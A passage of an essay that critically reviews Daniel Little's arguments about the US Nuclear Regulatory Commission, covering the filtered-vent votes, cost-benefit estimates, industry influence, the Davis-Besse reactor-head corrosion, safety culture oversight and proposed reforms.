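The rule is weaker than it might have been. The commissioners approved it 3 to 2, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. An earlier NRC draft would have required owners to integrate their disaster plans with the plant's existing emergency procedures, but the published summary of the rule's main provisions does not include this. Owners also need to protect the emergency equipment only against natural events as large as those in the plant's design basis, so a bigger flood could wreck the equipment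 meant for responding to it.

The commissioners did shelve the task force's main proposal, as Little says, but he wrongly leaves the impression that they did almost nothing else.

### The vote on filters

Thirty-one American reactors had small containments of the same type as Fukushima's or a related type. If the core melts in one of these reactors, pressure can build until the containment fails. Operators can open a vent to prevent that, but the vent releases radioactive gas. A filter on the vent would trap much of the radioactive material, and in November 2012 the NRC's staff recommended that the commissioners order one for each of these reactors.

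Little quotes Lochbaum and his co-authors, who write that the commissioners voted 3 to 2 in March 2013 to delay a filter requirement, but he himself describes this as a vote against the requirement. On March 19, the NRC announced a compromise. The commissioners ordered stronger vents that would work during a meltdown, and told the staff to study filtering and write a rule by March 2017. The chairman, Macfarlane (2013), gave the same account in a letter to Representative Edward Markey.

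The campaign group Beyond Nuclear instead counted the vote as 4 to 1 against ordering filters, in *NRC Commissioners vote down their staff recommendation for filtered vent* (2013). Only Macfarlane wanted to order them at once. Three commissioners preferred to write a rule first, and Kristine Svinicki voted against the order. The 3 to 2 figure may refer to the three who preferred to write a rule first.

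Little's wording eventually proved right. In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3 to 1 against even asking for public comment on filters, a decision that Markey (2015), by then a senator, complained about in *Filtered Vent Vote Adds to Litany of NRC Post-Fukushima Safety Failures*. That vote would have been a better example than the one Little chose.

### Whether the filters were worth the money

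Lochbaum and his co-authors set a $15 million filter against tens of billions of dollars in contaminated land, and think the choice looks simple. But it depends on how likely the accident is. Suppose the filter would avert a loss of $30 billion. It pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that loss by at least

$15 million ÷ $30 billion = 1/2,000

over the plant's remaining life. These reactors had an average of 25 years left on their licenses, so that is 1 in 50,000 per year. The NRC staff's best estimate of the chance of a core-damaging accident at such a reactor happened to be exactly 1 in 50,000 per year. On those figures, a filter breaks even only if every such accident would otherwise cost $30 billion and the filter would prevent all of it.

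The staff expected much less damage. One accident they simulated caused $850 million in property damage outside the plant. They also expected other systems, such as the pool of water the gas passes through on its way to the vent, to catch some of the radioactive material. They estimated the average benefit of a filter at $1.3 million per reactor, including avoided harm to health and to the plant itself. A filter would cost about $16.1 million, including upkeep. They then tried more pessimistic assumptions, and the last row below combines two of these.

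| Assumption | Benefit per reactor | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's best estimate | $1.3 million | –$14.8 million |
| Accidents ten times as likely | $13.4 million | –$2.7 million |
| Accident costs $33 billion | $11.6 million | –$4.5 million |
| Both | $116 million | +$100 million |

The third figure is lower than simple multiplication would give because the staff discounted future losses by 3 percent a year.

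Von Hippel thinks the NRC badly underestimates the damage. He served on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the lessons of Fukushima, and says the staff assumed an average of $2 billion in off-site damage from a release the size of Fukushima's. By the end of 2016, Japan's official estimate was about $125 billion. With that figure, the staff's formula gives the filter a benefit of $44 million, nearly three times its cost. But the contamination came from three reactors, and a third of the damage gives a benefit of a little under $15 million, slightly less than the filter's cost.

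The accident rate matters at least as much. Rose and Sweeting's historical rate of core melts is more than thirteen times the staff's figure. At that rate, a filter would pay for itself even with the staff's modest estimate of the damage, though the rate is probably too high for modern American reactors. The damage figures come from computer simulations, and Little repeats a warning from Lochbaum and his co-authors that the same accident code has given different results depending on who ran it.

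The staff recommended filters even though they knew their estimates were uncertain. In their full study, the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements*, they estimated that filters for all 31 reactors would cost $520 million to $670 million, while the benefits they could express in dollars were worth $42 million to $87 million. They argued that other benefits made up the difference, such as easier emergency planning and some protection against errors in their own estimates. That argument is sensible, but it is a judgment, and a commissioner could disagree in good faith. The agency's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had endorsed an alternative, in which owners would try to achieve a similar reduction with equipment they already had.

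In 2013 the commissioners decided not to order filters, which was the outcome the industry wanted. Lochbaum and his co-authors describe the industry's campaign to persuade the commissioners that filters were unnecessary. Power Magazine reported that many people saw the decision as an industry victory, though industry representatives denied having opposed filters. Evidence that the commissioners would have ordered filters without the campaign is missing.

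A longer record of votes would help in judging the industry's influence over the NRC. Senator Markey's office compiled a record for 2011, which includes a 3 to 2 vote against a staff proposal to count radioactive leaks in the agency's ratings of plants. But Markey was a critic of the NRC, and a fair count should also include the expensive measures the commissioners imposed, such as the 2012 orders.

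### The opposite complaint

Many people think the NRC regulates too much. Longstreth and colleagues report that it issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating license, and the second took thirteen. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. Of the plant employees it surveyed, 41 percent reported retribution from the NRC for refusing a request. Utilities paid for the study, but audits by the NRC's inspector general supported some of its conclusions.

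An anonymous reviewer of Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear risk answers this complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), arguing that a regulator has to examine every path by which a small fault could become a disaster, because one unguarded path is enough. This explains why the NRC examines so many valves and switches, but it doesn't show that any particular requirement is worth its cost, which is what the critics dispute.

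In *Technology lock-in accidents*, Little comes close to saying that an agency could be too lenient with existing plants and too hard on new designs. In the 1950s, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed a reactor cooled by molten salt, as part of what Little calls the "loopy idea" of an atomic-powered aircraft. It runs at atmospheric pressure and has no cooling water to flash into steam, so it can't have the kind of steam explosion he fears in light water reactors. But the NRC's licensing rules were built around light water reactors, so a company working on a molten salt design in 2018 expected to wait at least ten years for a license. By Little's account, the rules make the public less safe by holding back a safer design, though he never calls this overregulation.

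Little does not connect it with capture either, although he could have. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Strict licensing rules would be evidence of capture if the owners of light water reactors had lobbied to keep them unchanged, but Little offers no evidence that they did.

His argument also depends on molten salt reactors being safer. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of Lochbaum's co-authors, doubts this. In *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better*, Lyman (2021) concludes that nearly all the proposed alternatives to light water reactors improve on them too little to justify their risks. The molten salt designs he considers avoid the steam explosion but introduce other hazards. Their fuel is dissolved in salt that circulates at 650 degrees Celsius or more, and they generally need a chemical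 plant on site to treat the fuel and elaborate equipment to capture highly radioactive gases. Little links to a critical assessment of molten salt reactors at the end of his post, but still calls the designs that lost out "both safer and more economical."

### The NRC since 2024

Since Little's last nuclear post, Congress and the president have both pushed the NRC toward faster licensing. The ADVANCE Act, which passed in 2024 with large majorities from both parties, directed the agency to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, in which he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and gave it eighteen months to revise its regulations. He had already ordered the agency that February to send its rules to the White House for review.

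In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, the first sitting commissioner any president had removed. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court has since affirmed the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. More than 500 of the NRC's roughly 2,800 staff left during the year, according to Geiger.

The new chairman, Ho Nieh, has said that "the NRC will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment." In March 2026, 21 months ahead of schedule, the agency finished a set of licensing rules not tied to light water reactors, which should reduce the lock-in that Little described. Three of the five commissioners have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about one in five over the agency's history. Nieh was an executive at the utility Southern Nuclear, but he also spent more than twenty years at the NRC and is the first former resident inspector to become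 a commissioner. That background could make him sympathetic to owners or hard for them to mislead.

Little would probably see these events as confirmation, since he wrote in 2019 that Trump's appointments to regulatory agencies showed all the defects Perrow had identified. The events do show that politicians can redirect the NRC quickly, but they fit less well with the claim that the industry has captured the agency. Congress changed the NRC's mission openly and by a wide margin, so anyone who calls the result capture has to explain why elected legislators were wrong about the public interest.

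The industry was also divided. Bowen and Ponangi (2026), in *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, summarize a private discussion among former commissioners and senior staff. One participant believed that startups with backers close to the White House were behind the executive orders, while companies already working with the NRC, such as TerraPower and X-energy, were content with the agency. Others wanted the industry's main associations to speak up for a strong regulator because they thought nuclear power would suffer if the public stopped trusting the NRC. Little's account does not allow for companies that want a strong regulator.

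Perrow thought that the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA would do better under clear presidential authority than under Congress. Little reported this in 2012 without applying it to the NRC, and the argument doesn't fit the NRC well. Homeland Security had to coordinate many activities while committee chairs competed to oversee it, so a single person in charge might have helped. The NRC's main job is to refuse permission when a plant isn't safe enough, and the president may be the person who most wants the plant built. Under presidential control, the agency takes on the president's priority, which in 2025 was speed. That year an official told the NRC to "rubber-stamp" designs that the Department of Energy had already approved.

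A president who cared most about safety could use the same powers to make the NRC stricter, and there is no evidence yet that American reactors have become more dangerous. One participant in the discussion saw no immediate threat to safety, but expected any problems to appear after the people responsible had left office. Presidential pressure may also be harder to see. The NRC has traditionally published each commissioner's vote and the reasons for it. Another participant said that if the White House now changes a safety rule during its review, the public will not know how the disagreement was settled.

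## Safety culture, weak enforcement and Little's remedies

Besides criticizing political pressure on the NRC, Little argues in his August 2022 post, *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety*, that the agency has almost no ability to regulate bad management, one of the main causes of accidents. He says Charles Perrow, Diane Vaughan and other social scientists have shown that management failures almost always contribute to a major accident. But the NRC relies on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which has no good way to include bad management. The agency therefore largely leaves plant owners to look after their own safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats safety. Little blames this on the NRC's insistence on numbers and the industry's resistance to "intrusive" inspection.

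He takes the history from Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, who published an article in 2021 about the agency's dealings with social scientists.

### The search for a measure of management

The NRC long believed that it should regulate plants and not people. Three Mile Island made this hard to defend, and in 1982 the agency hired the Battelle Human Affairs Research Center to help it find a way to evaluate management. *Organizational Analysis and Safety for Utilities with Nuclear Power Plants* (Osborn, Olson and colleagues, 1983) reviewed general research on organizations and used it to model how organizational factors might affect plant safety. But the NRC wanted correlations between such factors and safety before it would write a standard, and the Battelle work never led to a standard. In the mid-1980s the agency deferred instead to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which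 the utilities had founded after Three Mile Island to evaluate one another's plants.

Little says that a serious event in 1983 at Davis-Besse, a plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, drew attention back to management. His date is wrong, since NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) dates the event to June 9, 1985. The plant lost all the water feeding its two steam generators, which boiled dry. According to the NRC, a relief valve then opened three times and was slow to close after the third. This was uncomfortably like Three Mile Island, and a relief valve had already stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977. If anything, the later date helps Little's argument, because INPO was more than five years old by then.

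In 1988 a National Academy of Sciences panel urged the NRC to study management. "Management can make or break a plant," its chairman, Neville Moray, told the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety. The panel's chapter on management, *Organizational Aspects of the Nuclear Industry*, consists mostly of questions. Do managers trained in the navy rely too much on the chain of command, so that reports of trouble don't reach the top? Can regulations overload the crews who have to follow them? Researchers had not yet answered such questions in 1988, but the panel was confident that they could.

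The NRC then paid for a large project at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The researchers identified more than 20 promising factors in five groups: control systems, communications, culture, decision making and personnel systems. They proposed to measure these with surveys, checklists, structured interviews and rating scales that tie each score to a description of behavior. The aim was to put the results into PRA. Not everyone at the agency took this kind of work seriously. Valerie Barnes, a research psychologist on the staff, recalled that her engineering colleagues took her for a therapist and thought her field "fluffy."

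The NRC gave up on the research in the mid-1990s. Assessing a plant this way was expensive and intrusive, the owners opposed it, and the researchers had trouble showing that plants with better scores were safer. In 1998 the commissioners considered five ways of dealing with management, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's auditors. They chose to infer the quality of management from how well the plant performed, and then stopped funding research into how to do this.

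The Reactor Oversight Process, which began in April 2000, put that choice into practice. Owners report performance indicators, such as unplanned changes in power and leaks of cooling water. Inspectors add their findings, and the NRC rates both by their importance for safety, from green (acceptable) through white and yellow to red. Little overlooks the inspectors when he says the system uses only quantitative factors, but neither the indicators nor the inspections directly assessed safety culture.

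### The hole in the reactor head

In March 2002 FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, found a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor's head, the six-inch-thick steel cap bolted to the top of the vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks in the tubes that carry the control rods, and over several years the acid had eaten through the steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

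There had been signs of this for years. Between late 1998 and May 2001, FirstEnergy had to clean boric acid off the air coolers in the containment building 28 times, which had seldom been necessary before. Acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust. NRC inspectors knew about this and called it a "distraction to plant personnel." A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown an inspector photographs of rust-colored acid on the head itself. The inspector didn't remember them, but said he would not have thought them significant.

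The new oversight process made the problem harder to see because it limited inspection reports to matters of more than minor importance. The plant's unexplained leakage was below the limit of one gallon a minute, so the reports stopped mentioning it. FirstEnergy later estimated the leak that made the hole at 0.025 gallons a minute. Davis-Besse received only green ratings. Lochbaum (2016), in *Rapid Regulator Response*, points out that on the same day in April 2002, the NRC announced that the plant was among the country's best performers and reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety.

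FirstEnergy fits Little's description of organizational failure well. For more than ten years it put off a modification that would have given workers better access to the reactor head, mainly because of the cost. Workers had to inspect and clean the head through five-by-seven-inch openings, and they left some of the acid behind because the company wanted to restart on schedule.

### The order the NRC did not issue

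The NRC nearly closed the plant before anyone knew about the hole. In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina had turned up cracks running around control-rod tubes, which can make a tube snap and shoot out of the head. That August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refueled at the end of March. NRC staff concluded in September that the plant failed four of five safety principles, and in November they sent the commissioners a draft order to shut it down.

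FirstEnergy then offered to shut down the reactor by February 16, run it slightly cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a tube broke. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing", and it later emerged that the operator would have other duties. The agency accepted the offer and dropped the order.

It had estimated the risk beforehand. The staff put the chance that a tube would break and cause a serious leak at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the core at 1 in 370:

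1/50 × 1/370 = 1/18,500 per year.

The NRC's guidance was generally to reject any change to a plant that added a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year or more, so this was more than five times the threshold. Officials said afterwards that the risk was acceptable because it would last only seven weeks. The agency put the added risk for that period at about 1 in 200,000, though scaling the annual figure to seven weeks gives about 1 in 140,000. The suggested ceiling in its guidance on relaxing a plant's technical limits was 1 in 2 million. GAO's consultants thought the true risk was higher because the staff had left corrosion out of the calculation.

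This counts against part of Little's argument, that the NRC is too committed to numbers. Here the NRC had a number that was unacceptable under its own guidance and let the plant run anyway.

In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and that it had come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant. GAO pointed out that the NRC could get that proof at Davis-Besse only by shutting the plant down.

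In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC chairman Meserve (2003) rejected four of the inspector general's five findings as "unjustified, unfair, and misleading." He wrote that the expert staff had agreed that the plant could run until February, and that the cracks were of the kind they had predicted. He argued that it was unfair to judge the decision by the corrosion, because nobody had known about it. He did accept that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner.

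Meserve is right about the cracks, but the corrosion was less of a surprise than he suggests. According to the NRC brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the agency and the industry had considered in 1993 whether undetected leaks could badly corrode a reactor head, and had decided that someone would notice the leak before that happened. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the charge about money. The agency had kept no record of the meeting at which it made the decision.

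### What changed afterwards

Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, still a record when Lochbaum reviewed the case in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017). The shutdown and restart preparations cost the company about $640 million, so the fine added less than 1 percent. FirstEnergy replaced the plant's management, and the NRC let the plant restart on condition that outsiders assess its safety culture every year for five years.

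Little says that the NRC did not extend these requirements to other plants, but it did make owners examine their reactor heads more thoroughly and trained inspectors to recognize boric acid corrosion. GAO also wanted a method for assessing safety culture at every plant. The NRC refused, saying this would amount to managing the plants. In 2006 it partly changed its mind and revised the oversight process so that inspectors consider whether a weak safety culture contributed to the problems they find.

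The NRC's current policy defines a good safety culture as a "collective commitment by leaders and individuals to emphasize safety over competing goals." The policy states what the agency expects but is not an enforceable rule, and plant owners assess the culture themselves. The NRC steps in when it sees signs of trouble. At San Onofre in California in 2010, nearly a quarter of the workers it interviewed thought managers would retaliate against anyone who brought the agency a safety concern. The NRC warned the owner, which drew up a 33-step plan. In 2016 the agency wrote to the owner of Watts Bar in Tennessee after control room operators complained that managers were putting the schedule before safety.

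Lochbaum judges these interventions successful and lasting. Since he is the critic Little relies on most, this is a serious objection to Little's claim that the NRC can hardly enforce safety culture standards. But most of the interventions began with complaints from workers, so the method depends on workers still being willing to complain.

Lochbaum's organization, the Union of Concerned Scientists, also says in *Disaster by Design/ Safety by Intent #53* that the NRC generally sets its requirements at about the right level but fails to enforce them. The NRC's own task force on Davis-Besse made 51 recommendations, and only four suggested looking at whether the rules should be stricter. The rules already prohibited any leak from the reactor vessel.

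In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved changes that, with others already made or proposed, reduce routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the agency's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The staff argue in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King 2026) that plants have become safer. Events that could have led toward core damage fell by about 60 percent in 25 years, and emergency shutdowns fell by about half. That is good evidence for some reduction in inspections. But the staff also proposed spending fewer hours on boric acid corrosion. And the commissioners decided that the teams that check how owners find and fix their own problems will visit every three years instead of every two, with two fewer people (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). FirstEnergy's failure to fix problems it knew about was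 central to what went wrong at Davis-Besse.

### Whether safety culture needs a number

Little calls the NRC's demand for measurement "thoroughly positivistic and erroneous." Positivism here is the view that only what scientists can measure and test counts as knowledge. He is right that sociologists can learn a lot about an organization by watching and interviewing the people in it. By 2004, regulators in Canada, Finland, Sweden, the United Kingdom and other countries were assessing safety culture, or reviewing plant owners' assessments of it, without a PRA figure for it.

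But a regulator also has to treat owners alike and defend its decisions when they object. King reports that people saw the rating system the NRC dropped in 2000 as inconsistent and highly subjective. Under its replacement, the agency's regional offices still differed in how many low-level violations they recorded, with the gap widest in 2013. If inspectors disagree about which violations are too minor to write down, they will probably disagree more about whether a manager has the right priorities.

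The weak correlations are harder for Little to dismiss. Asking whether plants with better communication have fewer accidents is a test of the theory, not positivism. But serious events are so rare that the research might have missed a real effect. Suppose that 20 of 100 plants are badly managed, and that bad management doubles the rate of serious events from one per 100 years of operation to two. Over five years, the badly managed plants would have two events on average, compared with one if management made no difference. But even if it made no difference, they would have two or more about a quarter of the time by chance. The Brookhaven results therefore gave little reason to conclude that management doesn't matter, but they did justify not fining anyone over a score.

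The NRC also feared that owners would feel less responsible for safety if it supervised their managers. GAO replied that the NRC could watch for signs of decline without telling anyone how to run a plant. The NRC had mostly left Davis-Besse alone as a "good performer," and this did not make its owner, FirstEnergy, take responsibility for safety.

The political scientist Joseph Rees makes the best case for leaving management to the industry in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which concluded that INPO had made American plants considerably safer. The title refers to plant owners, because an accident at one plant threatens them all. INPO sends experienced people from other utilities to evaluate a plant, and a chief executive whose plant does badly is embarrassed in front of the others. Rees also thought that INPO needed the NRC behind it, because a stubborn owner had more to fear from the government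 than from INPO.

The improvement since 2000 is consistent with Rees's view, but INPO and the NRC were watching the same plants, so it is hard to say which deserves the credit. INPO also had its failures. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding control room staff asleep, and INPO's evaluations did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Because INPO keeps those evaluations confidential, outsiders have difficulty judging how well it works.

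### Little's remedies

Little suggests remedies across several posts rather than in a single program of reform. In 2012 he called for "strong, well-resourced, well-staffed, and independent" regulators, which would address both capture and the shortage of inspectors. The NRC's regional office had no senior engineer assigned to Davis-Besse for most of the year beginning in June 1997, and again for eight months up to May 2000. But GAO was not certain that more inspectors would have followed up the signs of corrosion, and the inspectors who saw the signs did not know what they meant, so the NRC would have to spend money on expertise as well as staff. Independence is harder to obtain, because Congress and the president would have to grant it, and both have recently used their power over the NRC to speed up licensing. The agency's staff also have to feel free to speak. Lochbaum cites a 2012 survey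 in which 39 percent of them did not believe they could tell their supervisor the truth without fear of reprisal.

Little hopes that a "constituency for safety", made up of public interest groups and the press, can counter the industry's political power. But, following the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, he says that the general public pays attention to few issues and not for long, while companies never lose interest in the rules that affect their profits. Public attention is also local. Many people on Long Island fought the Shoreham nuclear plant, but people in Chicago and Dallas did not join them. In keeping with this pattern, inspections became stricter after *Time* magazine's 1996 cover story on the Millstone plant in Connecticut, but the stricter inspections ended after Senator Domenici's threat.

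Little answers that organizations can keep working when the public loses interest. The Union of Concerned Scientists has worked on reactor safety for decades, and after Davis-Besse the campaign group NIRS published its own account of the shelved order. But these groups need donors, who are members of the same public. They also need information, which is hard to get if the NRC doesn't record its decisions or INPO keeps its evaluations private.

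In 2023 Little endorsed the "safety case", a method that the sociologist Andrew Hopkins recommends. The operator has to identify what could go wrong at a plant and convince the regulator that it has each hazard under control before it may run the plant. Britain adopted the method for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988. Requiring a safety case would address the problem that the inspector general described at Davis-Besse, because the owner would have to prove that the plant was safe instead of the NRC having to prove that it was dangerous.

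Little mentions the safety case only in passing and doesn't consider how it might fail. The NRC's August 2001 request was a small version of one, since owners who wanted to delay inspection had to justify the delay. FirstEnergy supplied a justification and the NRC accepted it. A safety case depends on an honest operator and a regulator able to find the flaws in the operator's submission, so it shares some of the weakness of delegated regulation.

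In the same post, Little imagines a world in which the executives and staff of dangerous businesses have all read four to six detailed studies of major accidents. This would be an inexpensive remedy for ignorance and complacency, but it would do less about pressure to keep a plant running. Davis-Besse is on his reading list, but its managers could already have learned from the events of 1977 and 1985 at their plant, and from the severe corrosion found on the reactor heads of two other American plants in 1987.

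Perrow doubts that better regulation would be enough. Little reports that Perrow wants to keep hazards away from people, by not putting nuclear and chemical plants near cities or sending rail tankers of chlorine through them. Little goes further in a parenthesis and says that one could reasonably conclude from Perrow's examples that nuclear power is too dangerous to continue. Distance limits the harm when managers and regulators have both failed, though it doesn't make an accident less likely. The obstacles are the cost of moving plants, the companies and towns that depend on the present sites, and the fact that cities tend to grow toward a plant after it opens. The proposal could affect where companies build new reactors, but existing ones will stay where they are until they close.
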